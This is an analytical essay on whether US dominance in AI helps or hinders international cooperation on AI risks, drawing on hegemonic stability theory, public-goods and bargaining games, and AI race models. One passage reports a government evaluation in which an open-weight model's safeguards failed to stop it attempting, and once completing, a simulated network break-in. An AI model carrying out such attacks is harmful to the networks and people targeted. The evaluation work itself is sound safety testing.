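# Hegemonic stability and international cooperation on technology risks

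## The theory, the three tasks and the states involved

Hegemonic stability theory is the claim in international relations that states cooperate more readily, and for longer, when one of them is dominant. Scholars developed it in the 1970s to explain why the world economy held together under British leadership in the late nineteenth century and under American leadership after 1945, but broke down in between. Whether a dominant state helps cooperation is also a question for technology risks that cross borders, above all those of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The United States has most of the world's AI computing power and the strongest models. This may make shared risks easier to manage, because one government has the means and a reason to organise the work, or it may mainly allow that government to get its own terms.

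### The basic terms

A hegemon is a state that has far more of the relevant resources than any other and is willing to use them to shape rules. A regime is the set of rules, procedures and bodies through which states handle one issue. The inspections and reporting duties that govern civilian nuclear material are an example.

A public good is a benefit that nobody can be excluded from and that one user can enjoy without leaving less for others. A published warning about a flaw in common software comes close. A club good is also a shared benefit, but outsiders can be excluded. Early access to a powerful AI model is an example, since the developer and its government choose who gets it. A free rider enjoys a shared benefit without contributing its part. Public goods invite free riding because states benefit whether or not they contribute, and if enough states wait for others to contribute, nobody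 does. Club goods largely avoid this problem, but whoever controls access can use it to pressure others.

### Where the theory came from

*A Really Big Question* (Cohen 2008) traces the theory to Charles Kindleberger, an economist who had helped to draft the Marshall Plan. In *The World in Depression* (1973), Kindleberger argued that the slump of the 1930s went so deep because Britain could no longer stabilise the world economy and the United States was not yet willing to. He held that "there has to be a stabilizer, one stabilizer", to keep a market open for other countries' goods, lend long-term when business turned down, and supply emergency cash in a crisis. All of this costs money, and Kindleberger accepted that other countries would free-ride and the leader would carry more than its share.

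The political scientists Stephen Krasner and Robert Gilpin also linked dominance to order, but they gave the hegemon a different motive. Krasner argued in 1976 that world trade is most open while a hegemon is rising, though his trade data only partly supported this. In *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), Gilpin argued that the strongest members of any order build it to serve themselves, and that rising powers press for new rules as long as they expect to gain more from the change than they lose. A self-interested hegemon might force markets open for its own security, or threaten to cut off trade and investment until others contribute.

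Robert Keohane named the theory in 1980 but did not believe it. In *After Hegemony* (1984), he argued that a small group of states could do together what Kindleberger had assigned to one. Historical evidence also weakens the simple form of the theory. Barry Eichengreen's *Hegemonic Stability Theories of the International Monetary System* compares how the gold standard, the interwar system and the post-war Bretton Woods system of fixed exchange rates arose, ran and collapsed. Eichengreen found evidence both for and against the theory, and Cohen concludes from it that a hegemon was neither necessary nor sufficient.

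A distinction between two versions of the theory survived. In Kindleberger's version, the leader supplies a public good to which smaller states contribute little. In the version that Gilpin and Krasner developed, the leader uses what other states need from it to make them accept rules that suit it. A single hegemon can do both, for instance by attaching conditions to an emergency loan, so smaller states cannot tell whether they will gain just from knowing that the leader is a hegemon.

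### Three tasks that cross borders

The first task is to control dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities of an AI model that could cause large-scale harm, such as finding and exploiting software flaws or helping to make biological weapons. Governments have to decide who may build, obtain and use models with these abilities, but models are easy to copy and share. Many Chinese developers release "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and run because the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are published.

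Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, is one example. In July 2026, shortly before the planned release of its weights, two government testing bodies examined it together, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. In one of ten attempts, it completed a 32-step break-in on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The simulation had no active defenders, so real networks should be harder. Still, no government can recall weights once people have copied them. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* quotes the British institute on "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" from open models.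 The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy, and that much of this use was hard to track.

The second task is setting evaluation standards. An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do and how it behaves, and a standard fixes the tasks, the conditions and the result that should cause alarm. Companies offer the same model in many countries, so each government needs results it can trust, often about a foreign product. The test conditions can change the results. In the Kimi K3 test, the two institutes switched off the outer safeguards of the American models in the comparison to measure their full ability. They also estimated Kimi K3's overall cyber skill from a single benchmark of 41 problems, while other models had faced a broader set. Both choices are defensible, but the Chinese government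 could dispute either. Agreement was lacking even within the United States. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that industry-wide confusion over how to measure AI risk was slowing preparations.

The remaining task is incident response, in which governments warn one another of serious events over agreed lines, called incident channels, and act on the warnings. Countries need these channels because they run the same software. All 41 problems in that benchmark concern flaws in V8, a component of Google's Chrome browser. An AI system that turned a new V8 flaw into a working attack would endanger Chrome users everywhere, and the first government to notice might not be the one with the most to lose. Axios reported that leaders of the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned in June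 2026 that AI models were only months from dramatically accelerating cyber threats.

The three tasks produce different kinds of goods. When a developer holds back a dangerous model, everyone is safer, including people in countries that restrain no developers, so states are always tempted to free ride. A published test method is close to a public good, while access to an unreleased model for testing is a club good. A warning can be either, depending on who receives it.

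### Is the United States a hegemon in AI?

Most scholars who debated the theory in the 1970s and 1980s assumed that the United States was in decline, because its share of world output had fallen from a third in 1950 to less than a quarter in 1975. Susan Strange, a British political economist, replied that the country still dominated the structures other countries depended on, such as finance and new technology. Keohane later conceded that she was right. For AI, too, it makes sense to ask both how far ahead the United States is and who depends on whom.

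The American lead is widest in computing power. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. That is a ratio of about seven to one, while 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts it at roughly 16 to one. These estimates differ widely, but both show American dominance. The gap in production is even wider. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading chip designer, to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power in 2026 as the American company Nvidia. Smuggling narrows the gap in computing power somewhat. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips into China by the end of 2025 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million), roughly a third of the country's total.

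The gap in model quality is narrower, and it changes. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier of its capabilities index since 2023 has come from the United States, with Chinese models behind by seven months on average and by four to 14 months overall. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, about eight months behind in April 2026. In July, the Chinese model Kimi K3 came out and beat the best American models in one set of coding tests, and Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But Kimi K3 ranked third in the world that month on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's ranking and had fallen to ninth by September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

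Estimates of the US lead over China conflicted in the autumn. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese model trailed by only 3% on the LiveBench test in October, down from 15% earlier in the year. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on Artificial Analysis's index and the best Chinese model 47, after a change of method that slightly disadvantaged Chinese models. A percentage gap on one test is poor evidence in either direction, because it depends on how hard the questions are. Estimates in months are easier to compare. 80,000 Hours put the gap at about six and a half months in December, close to Epoch AI's long-run average.

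Specific skills matter more than general scores for controlling dangerous capabilities, and the American lead looked larger in those skills. In the joint British and American test, Kimi K3 failed to run its own code on the target, the most severe kind of exploit, in any of 41 problems. The strongest models did so in an average of 20.

Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Chinese models stayed behind in evaluations throughout the year, while people in the Washington debate kept treating China as about to catch up. This matters for the theory because a government that believes its lead is slipping has less reason to pay for goods that its rival will share.

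China depends heavily on the United States for AI. 80,000 Hours reports that American chips will provide about two-thirds of Chinese AI computing power by the end of 2027. Chinese companies buy these chips, smuggle them or, most often, rent them in data centres abroad. They also train their models on the outputs of stronger American models, which is called distillation. The Institute for Progress, a think tank cited by 80,000 Hours, estimates that distillation closes about half of the capability gap.

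But the United States does not control every chokepoint, meaning a resource or service that others need and that one state can cut off. One Dutch company, ASML, builds the most advanced chip-making machines, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. Washington needed the Dutch government's help to keep ASML's best machines out of China. It also needs help from states that are not its allies. Much of the computing power that Chinese companies rent is in Malaysia and Singapore. Chinese imports of servers from those two countries fell by about 80% after Malaysia, under American pressure, began to require export permits for AI chips.

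The one market the United States does not lead is open-weight models, where the House Homeland Security Committee concluded that no American model can compete with Chinese ones on price and performance. This improves every other state's outside option, meaning what it gets if there is no agreement. A government that Washington refuses access to an American model can download a Chinese one that is perhaps half a year behind. That is good enough for many uses, though it may not be for defence against the newest cyberattacks.

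The American government does not own most of what makes the country dominant. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate. OpenAI and Anthropic, which make many of the strongest models, rent nearly all of their computing power from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. The government therefore has to work through law, export licences, contracts and persuasion, and the companies have their own interests. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has pressed for more chip sales to China, which other Americans have pressed to reduce.

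Measured by resources, the United States is a hegemon in computing power, although allies help make the chips. It also leads in AI models, but with a close competitor. The definition also requires will, and only American conduct on each task can show whether the United States has it.

### Three expectations and how to tell them apart

The two versions of the theory, and Keohane's objection to both, lead to different forecasts about AI. If the leader pays for cooperation, the United States will fund testing, warnings and safeguards that others can use, because it gains enough to justify the expense. If the leader compels cooperation, the United States will trade access to chips and models for rules it prefers. If Keohane is right that no leader is needed, states with a common interest will organise the work themselves, whether or not the United States takes part. Five signs help to distinguish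 these forecasts.

| Sign | The leader pays | The leader compels | No leader is needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The United States, beyond its share | Others pay much of the cost, under pressure | Several states split the cost |
| Whose draft becomes the text | An American draft, with room for others' wishes | An American draft, with little change | A joint draft, or one from another state |
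| Who can be shut out | Hardly anyone | Any state that refuses the terms | States that do not contribute |
| Whether rivals join | Yes, because the benefit is cheap | Only under pressure; otherwise they build their own bodies | Yes, where interests overlap |
| Whether work goes on when the leader stays away | It shrinks or stops | It stops once the pressure lifts | It continues |

No sign is decisive alone. An American draft may win because the United States has the most experienced testers, which is consistent with either a generous or a domineering leader. Funding is also ambiguous, since a state may willingly fund a body that it controls. The power to exclude others is stronger evidence of domination, because a leader that wanted only to supply a public good would have little use for it, except where sharing would help an attacker. If work continues without the leader, that is evidence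 against the need for one only if others have taken over the costs, because a body can run for years on the leader's earlier funding and expertise.

The Kimi K3 test is a mixed case. It looks like a public good provided by a leader and its ally, because the two governments ran it and published results that officials in Beijing can read as easily as anyone. But the same two governments also chose the tasks and graded a Chinese company's product.

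Britain's part in that test raises a further difficulty, because states that rely on the United States for their defence have reasons to go along with Washington that have nothing to do with AI. An ally's signature on an American text is therefore weak evidence that the terms are good. The signature of a non-allied state, such as Malaysia or India, is better evidence, unless Washington obtained it by threatening to withhold chips.

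## Public-goods models: when a dominant state pays for cooperation

The idea of a leader that pays for everyone comes from the American economist Mancur Olson, whose *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explained why groups often fail to get what all their members want. Kindleberger applied this reasoning to states and returned to it in a 1981 article on dominance and leadership. For example, five states could share a system that warns of cyberattacks. It costs 10 to build, and every state receives the warnings whether or not it has paid. One large state, which has the most computers to protect, would gain 12, and the other four would gain 2 each.

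The large state builds the system alone, because 12 is more than 10. No small state would do so, and even the four together would gain only 8. Olson called a group privileged when one member gains enough from a public good to pay for all of it. After paying, the leader keeps 2, the same amount each small state gets for nothing. Olson described this as the exploitation of the great by the small, and researchers have since looked for it in the military budgets of alliances and among volunteers in laboratory games. The leader could threaten not to build the system unless the others contribute, but they have little reason to believe the threat, because the leader would lose 2 by carrying it out.

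A leader of this kind pays only for what is worth the price to itself. If the system cost 13, the leader would not build it, although the five states together would gain 20. The leader also provides less than would be best for the group. Suppose a better version costs another 8 and would bring the leader a further 6 and each of the others a further 1. The group would gain 10 for a cost of 8, but the leader would lose 2 by paying for it alone, so all five states get only the basic version.

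### When the leader no longer gains enough

If the leader's gain falls to 8 and the other four states gain 3 each, the total is still 20, but no state gains enough to pay 10 alone. The simple form of hegemonic stability theory predicts that nobody builds the system. But the leader and any one other state would together gain 11, and the four smaller states would together gain 12, so either group could cover the cost and still have a net gain.

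This possibility is central to the best-known formal criticism of the theory, *The limits of hegemonic stability theory* (Snidal, 1985). Snidal pointed out that the theory assumes both that the issue concerns a public good and that states cannot act collectively. The second assumption is doubtful when the group is small. If the four smaller states pay 2.5 each, every one of them gains 0.5. None can stop paying and keep the benefit, because the remaining three gain only 9 in total and would have to close the system. The leader and one partner depend on each other in the same way, with the leader paying anything between 7 and 8 and the partner paying the rest.

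Snidal went further and showed with simple models that the decline of a hegemon may leave states better off in total, with a fairer division of the gains. This could happen with the improved warning system. A leader that pays alone never buys it, but states that have already had to agree on sharing costs can agree to share its cost too. Hovi and Rasch (1986), in *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*, thought Snidal's defence of the claim was ill-founded but reached a similar conclusion with a different model.

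A group that could pay for the system may still not do so. The leader would most like the four small states to build it, since the leader would then gain 8 without contributing. Each small state would prefer that the leader pick another as its partner, because the partner gains at most 1 while the other three gain 3 each. So all five may wait for someone else to start.

Keohane (1982) argued in *The Demand for International Regimes* that institutions make it easier to get past this point. In the example, the leader and its partner have only 1 to spare between them, and the four smaller states have 2. If finding partners, haggling over shares and checking who has paid cost more than that, neither deal is worth making. Keohane took the problem from the economics of market failure. World politics has no clear legal framework that makes states liable for their actions, and information and negotiation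 are expensive. A regime with settled rules and a shared record of what each state has done reduces all of these costs, and states can use it again for the next agreement. Keohane also objected that hegemonic stability theory explained how easily regimes could be supplied but did little to explain why governments wanted them.

Repeated interaction also helps states cooperate. In *After Hegemony*, Keohane (1984) drew on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by cheating, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither cheated. Players who meet only once therefore have reason to cheat, but those who meet repeatedly may not, because a player who cheats now loses the other's cooperation later.

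The warning system becomes a repeated game if its costs and benefits recur every year and each of the five states pays half of what it gains, which is 4 for the leader and 1.5 for each of the others. A small state that skips a payment saves 1.5 and still receives the warnings, as long as the others make up the difference. If the others instead switch the system off for the next two years, the small state loses its net gain of 1.5 in each of those years. Skipping the payment then leaves it worse off, unless it cares little about the future.

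But switching off a public good punishes everyone. The leader would lose 4 a year because 1.5 went unpaid, so it would be tempted to cover the shortfall and carry on. *Choosing How to Cooperate* (Stone, Slantchev and London 2008) models this difficulty as a repeated interaction. The largest state chooses a coalition and demands the same level of effort from every member. If anyone falls short, the coalition stops producing the good for a set number of rounds. Even the leader never gains enough to contribute alone, so the group is not privileged. For cooperation to last, the smallest member must gain enough to keep contributing, and the leader must prefer the stoppage to carrying on without the defector. Higher demands drive out small states, which must make the extra effort even though their own contributions hardly change the total.

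The outcome depended on the leader's size, but not as hegemonic stability theory would suggest. A large leader formed a narrow coalition that contributed a lot, and it was more inclined to build institutions. As the hegemon declined, more states generally took part, but the coalition did less. Much of this follows from the rule of equal effort. Stone and colleagues acknowledge that a leader could get every state to join if it were free to set a separate quota for each country, but they consider this unrealistic because most international agreements fix contributions by general rules.

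For AI, the model gives reason to be careful about inferring the leader's strategy from which states take part. If the United States cooperates closely with a few allies while China and most non-allied states remain outside, the United States may be excluding them to get its way, or the programme may be so demanding that few states want to join.

### Founding a regime and keeping one

A defender of the theory can accept most of this and still argue that cooperation needs a leader at the start. Keohane largely agreed. He thought that regimes are easier to maintain than to create and that American dominance helped to explain the economic regimes founded after 1945, although he also thought that states could found regimes without a hegemon if their shared interests were strong enough. His main claim was that a regime need not collapse when the state that founded it weakens.

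Suppose that building the warning system costs 6 of the 10 and running it costs 4. Two small states that gain 3 each could not have founded the system, but their combined gain of 6 is enough to cover the running costs. Stone and colleagues make the related point that building an institution itself takes collective action, so the benefits of institutions do not explain where they come from.

Governments that want rules for AI are mostly still at the founding stage, when even Keohane gave a leader an important role. They can save some of the work by starting from existing bodies, since new regimes tend to grow out of old ones and the trust these have built up. Two of Keohane's other conditions for cooperation without a hegemon were that a few states determine the outcome and that they can watch one another closely. Frontier AI meets the first condition well, because so few countries can build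 the strongest models, but it meets the second badly. AI development is easier to hide than warships or tariffs, so a government may not know what a company in another country is training or which safeguards it has left out.

### How individual efforts add up

In the example so far, it makes no difference who pays for the system, but in other cases it often matters who makes the effort. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer described three ways in which individual efforts can combine into a public good. The table applies them to a leader that makes an effort of 10 and four other states that each make an effort of 2, and then shows the effect of doubling the leader's effort.

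| Rule | What everyone gets | Leader's effort is 10 | Leader's effort is 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best shot | The largest single effort | 10 | 20 |
| Sum | All efforts added together | 18 | 28 |
| Weakest link | The smallest single effort | 2 | 2 |

Scott Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* (2007) sorts global problems using these distinctions. Deflecting an asteroid is a best-shot problem because one successful mission protects the whole planet. Cutting greenhouse gases is a sum problem because a tonne cut anywhere counts the same. Eradicating a disease is a weakest-link problem. As long as smallpox circulated in one country, it could return to the others. A dominant state can solve a best-shot problem alone and contribute heavily to a sum problem. In a weakest-link problem, further effort of its own achieves nothing, so it has to change what another state does.

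A method for evaluating AI models is close to a best-shot good. Once one institute works out how to measure whether a model can break into a company network and publishes the tasks and scoring, every other government can use them. Several mediocre tests can't replace a good one. The United States or Britain could therefore supply evaluation methods alone, since the work depends more on skilled testers and access to models than on having the largest computers. Neither could establish a shared standard alone, because a standard is useful only if other governments adopt it.

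Control of dangerous capabilities is much closer to the weakest-link case. If every American company holds back a model that can attack computer networks, but one company elsewhere publishes the weights of a similar model, attackers can download that one, and extra caution in the United States cannot make up for it. Only developers that can build such a model count as links, however, which leaves a handful of companies in very few countries. The American lead also postpones the problem. Until a foreign developer can match the capability, the United States controls the only links and can use the time to repair vulnerable software. Based on estimates of how far Chinese models trail, that time is roughly half a year for a typical model, and perhaps longer for the most dangerous skills.

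Incident response combines two of the rules, so a leader can pay for detecting attacks but not for every country's response. Detection is best shot, since the first government to notice an attack can alert all the others. Each country then has to repair its own systems, and attackers can use machines that one country leaves unprotected to attack the rest.

### Races to build a dangerous technology

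In a race, holding back also risks letting a rival win the prize. Researchers have built several models of how this risk affects safety, and whether it helps if one competitor is far ahead. The earliest and simplest is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability between zero and some maximum, then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works properly. If the AI doesn't work properly, everyone suffers a disaster.

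A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all capabilities are public and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the runner-up can win only by choosing a safety level slightly below s − Δ. Its chance of avoiding disaster is then about s − Δ, so winning is worth about that much to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The runner-up therefore stays out of the contest as long as s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, or equivalently s ≤ Δ/e.

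So the leader sets a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.6, the safety level is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is one half. Either doubling the lead or halving the enmity would make the leader fully cautious. When two teams are tied, the safety level falls to zero. This result is the best formal support for hegemonic stability theory on technology risk, because a leader far enough ahead takes every precaution out of self-interest and the whole world benefits.

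Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowledge of capabilities can increase the risk of disaster. For two teams with enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 2, their formulas give no risk if neither team knows its own or the other's capability, a 33% risk if each team knows only its own, and a 42% risk if both are public. Public knowledge is dangerous because teams that discover they are close start to cut corners on safety. If that is right, published evaluations that show how close two countries are could make a race worse.

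Whether they do depends on how much luck is involved. In the 2013 model, the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) replaced this rule with a formula in which the state that is ahead is more likely to win but not certain to. If two states have net scores k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)), where e is now the usual mathematical constant and m measures how decisive a lead is. A state that is 0.25 ahead wins 56% of the time when m is 1 and 82% of the time when m is 6.

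Decisive races are generally more dangerous because a small sacrifice of safety greatly increases the chance of winning. Decisiveness (m) also determines whether openness helps. In the high-enmity case that Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate, public information is riskier than private information only when m is above about 6. Below that, the benefit of learning that a rival is far away outweighs the danger of learning that it is close. Nobody has measured m for AI, but the model suggests that openness is safer while it is still unclear which research will succeed, and riskier once the method is known and competitors only have to carry it out faster.

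Their main example of the effects of secrecy is the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of long-range missiles, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles as fast as it could rather than giving up. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had four, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000. A country that is ahead can therefore race as if it were desperately behind, which is a reason to worry about the belief in Washington that China is about to catch up.

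Emery-Xu and colleagues also dropped the assumption that only the winner's precautions matter. In many races both sides test dangerous technology, so overall safety is a weighted sum of their precautions. Each state is then less responsible for the outcome and takes fewer precautions. If the two sides count equally, enmity is 0.9 and neither knows its own or the other's capabilities, they choose a safety level 45% lower than in a race where only the winner counts. This version is probably more realistic, since both American and Chinese developers run and release powerful models before either side has won.

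### When a lead buys caution

A large lead can also have the opposite effect from the one in the 2013 model. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) studied a race with many rounds. Two states gradually learn about a technology, and in each round they may deploy it or wait. The most powerful version a state can build gives it the best chance of winning, but the state understands that version least, so deploying it carries the greatest risk of a disaster that harms both sides. Weaker versions are safer, and at the highest level of knowledge the danger disappears.

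If the leader and the laggard are only moderately hostile, or the laggard's technology is too poor to win with, the laggard waits and a gap is safer than a tie. If they are very hostile and the laggard's technology might just work, the laggard gambles on it because it expects to lose otherwise. The leader may then take more risk too, to finish the race before the laggard causes a disaster. Letting the laggard catch up would then make both safer, because the laggard could get the same performance from a technology it understands better. A gap is therefore more dangerous than a tie when enmity multiplied by the laggard's chance of success with its inferior technology is high.

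China's position in AI could fit either description. Its models are good enough that deploying one early might bring a real advantage, which is the condition for a gamble, but its shortage of computing power makes that advantage less likely. Which description fits may also depend on the use, because a model half a year behind the frontier could be adequate for attacking poorly defended networks but useless for overtaking the United States in AI research.

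In the same model, a leader that gives away safety research reliably reduces the overall danger only once the technology is already fairly safe. Before that, making the technology a little safer may persuade states to use it when they had held back because of the risk. In one example with low enmity, both sides always deployed the most powerful version they had when the risk of disaster per attempt was below about 17%. When the risk was above about 20%, neither deployed anything while there was a gap between them. These results are for the least dangerous equilibrium, and real states could do worse because they may fail to coordinate on it. More enmity never made the race safer.

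More recent models differ on whether competitors can slow down at all. The most pessimistic, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), treats the development of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most things people can, as a race in which coming first brings a large advantage and a catastrophe would hit both sides. Suppose coming first is worth V and coming second L, and either side's deployment brings a catastrophe with probability p, with a loss of D for each. A state that goes first expects V − pD, and a state that lets its rival go first expects L − pD. The difference is V − L, which does not depend on p or D, so both states race however terrible the catastrophe would be.

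This works only if the rival is certain to deploy and the danger is the same no matter who deploys or when. If waiting lowers that danger, p, the terms no longer cancel. Evenly matched states have no room to wait, but a dominant state may, since its rival cannot deploy yet. A large lead therefore undermines the assumption that produces the race.

Even they may be able to avoid a race, though. In the model of *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can change their speed at any moment, from a complete pause to full speed. The danger depends on how far the more advanced firm has moved beyond a safety threshold, which rises as safety research progresses. When the danger is moderate, there are two stable outcomes. Each firm races if it expects the other to race. If it expects the other to pause, it is willing to pause too, as long as the firms are level and not too far past the threshold.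 Greater danger, faster safety research and more patience all favour pausing, but even very rapid safety research does not eliminate the racing outcome.

Two firms, or two countries, can stay in the better outcome without a dominant state, but each needs good reason to believe that the other will pause and that it would find out if the other did not. Keohane assigned this role to institutions. The result differs from that of the pessimistic model largely because of timing. A player that can see its rival speed up, and can respond, has less to fear from slowing down first.

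A leader gets more from pausing during its spare months if the main threat is the next training run than if it is the models already in use. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) distinguishes the danger of having a model of a given strength in use, which accumulates month by month, from the danger of training a stronger model whose properties are still unknown. Its baseline is an 18-month period from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. During that period, a developer at full speed devotes half of its computing power to making models stronger and 5% to safety. If the developer pauses work on stronger models, safety research can continue, and the findings reduce both dangers later. But the existing model stays in use, so its risk keeps accumulating.

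A leader could also persuade a laggard to give up one kind of technology by sharing other discoveries in return. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models such a pact. The pact needs no outside enforcer, because each side does better by keeping to it. Of all the race models, this one comes closest to Kindleberger's idea of a generous leader. When the rewards of being first are high, however, the pact can prevent a race only if the leader's advantage is moderate.

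All of these results concern a state that already has a lead. A government that speeds up to get one, planning to be careful later, loses some of the safety it hopes to gain. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) starts from a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which development is safe as long as an actor's most capable system stays within the range that the actor knows how to handle. Racing gives researchers less time to make progress on safety at each level of capability before the next level arrives. It also makes the actor less willing to stop when tests show that the limit is near.

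The lead that matters may be the one between companies rather than countries. In the 2013 model, Δ is the distance between the top two teams, wherever they are. Several American companies compete at the frontier, so the leader's closest rival is likely to be another American company. If the two are only weeks apart, a six-month lead over China gives neither much room for caution. The American government could create that room by binding both companies to the same rules, which it can do without any other state's agreement.

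## Bargaining models: how a dominant state gets its terms

In the warning-system example, all five states wanted the same system and differed only over who should pay. States can also agree that they need a common rule but disagree about which one. Suppose a leader and a partner each have a method for testing AI models before companies sell them. With a shared method, developers would need only one set of tests, and the two governments could compare results. But each government would rather keep its own method, because its testers know it and its companies have prepared for it.

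Game theorists call this a coordination game with conflicting interests. The traditional example, in the glossary entry *Battle of the Sexes*, is a couple who want to spend an evening together, but the husband prefers boxing and the wife prefers opera. For the two governments, suppose the leader gains 4 and the partner 2 if both use the leader's method, and these gains are reversed if both use the partner's. If the methods don't match, neither gains anything. Either method can last once both governments use it, because a government that abandoned it alone would drop to 0.

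Settling on one method is harder, because each government may hold out, hoping the other gives way. In the equilibrium where neither can predict the other, each insists on its own method two-thirds of the time. Their methods then differ in five cases out of nine, and each government gains only 1.33 on average. Each would gain more from a common method, even the one it likes less.

In *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), Krasner argued that international disputes over broadcasting, radio frequencies, telecommunications and satellite observation were mostly about how to divide the gains from cooperation. States disagreed over which point to choose on the Pareto frontier, the set of agreements under which no state can gain more unless another gains less. Keohane's theory dealt instead with gains that states miss altogether. Better information does not settle a dispute over division,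 and Krasner attributed the outcomes to the states' interests and relative power.

### When the leader can manage alone

In this example, a state's power depends on its outside option, which is how well it does without an agreement. Suppose the leader's AI industry is so large that its method is useful even if nobody else adopts it.

| Outcome | Leader gains | Partner gains |
|---|---|---|
| Both use the leader's method | 4 | 2 |
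| Both use the partner's method | 2 | 4 |
| The methods do not match | 2.5 | 0 |

The leader now does best with its own method whatever the partner does. If the partner adopts it, the leader gains 4 rather than 2.5. If the partner refuses, the leader gains 2.5, more than the 2 it would get by switching. The partner therefore adopts the leader's method, because it gains 2 by doing so and 0 by refusing. The two governments cannot sustain an agreement on the partner's method, although their combined gain from it would be the same.

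This result depends on the leader gaining more alone than under the partner's rule. If it gained only 1.5 alone, it would rather accept the partner's method than have no shared method, and either method could again be a stable outcome. A large lead in technology therefore gives a state control over the rules only if it would rather have no agreement than accept its partner's terms. Farrell (2024), in *How the Battle of the Sexes sheds light*, recalls that the political scientist Jack Knight used games of this kind to argue that power matters more to the emergence of social rules than most economists think.

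A leader that does well alone may not want a common rule. Krasner found that states formed no regime for broadcasting or satellite observation, where power was lopsided and they disagreed on basic principles. They did form regimes for telecommunications and radio frequencies, where no state could settle the matter alone. Two stations on the same frequency interfere with each other however powerful their governments are. These cases count against the simple form of hegemonic stability theory, because states agreed where even the strongest needed the others.

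### Joining at a loss

In the example so far, the partner ends with 2, up from 0 without a match. The political scientist Terry Moe observed in *Power and Political Institutions* (2005) that the same is true of Krasner's account generally, in which power determines how states divide the gains and nobody loses. Gruber (2000), in *Ruling the World*, argued that a state can lose by joining an institution and still join voluntarily. Powerful states may be able to create an institution that benefits them whether or not others take part, an ability Gruber called go-it-alone power. Other states can then join or stay out, but they can no longer return to their earlier situation.

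Suppose the leader and several other countries adopt its testing method and require it for every AI product they buy. The partner's companies lose customers, so its payoff without a match falls from 0 to −1. The leader also attaches a condition to membership, such as support for its export controls, that lowers the partner's payoff by 2.5 and raises the leader's by 2.5. Joining now leaves the partner with −0.5 and the leader with 6.5. The partner joins because −0.5 is better than −1, although it had 0 before the leader acted. With its old outside option, the partner would have accepted a condition that lowered its payoff by up to 2, and now the limit is 3.

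Unlike the leader's threat in the warning-system example, this one is credible, because the leader still gains 2.5 if the partner stays out.

The evidence for Gruber's argument is weaker than its logic. One of the main cases is the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA). In *Power Politics and the Free Trade Bandwagon* (1999), Gruber argued that the Mexican and Canadian governments joined without being bullied, although they "genuinely, and intensely, disliked" the arrangement. Moe's summary of Gruber's later book instead describes Canada as a founder alongside the United States, and only Mexico as reluctant. Moe also notes that it is difficult to calculate what each country expected from the alternatives. A government's signature therefore doesn't show whether it gained from the agreement or only avoided a larger loss.

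Loose rules are similarly ambiguous. Gruber (2003), in *Power Politics and the Institutionalization of International Relations*, argued that flexibility makes the states that lose from a regime less likely to challenge it later. Vague wording in an AI agreement could therefore mean that the leading state made concessions, or that it kept unhappy members in the agreement while giving up little.

### Large markets and rival standards

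Daniel Drezner's *All Politics Is Global* (2007) applied the idea of bargaining over rules to regulation and treated market size as the main source of power. Drezner wrote in Cato Unbound (2007) that governments that regulate large markets, at the time the United States and the European Union, set the rules that others follow. He considered agreement between such powers necessary and sufficient for effective global regulation.

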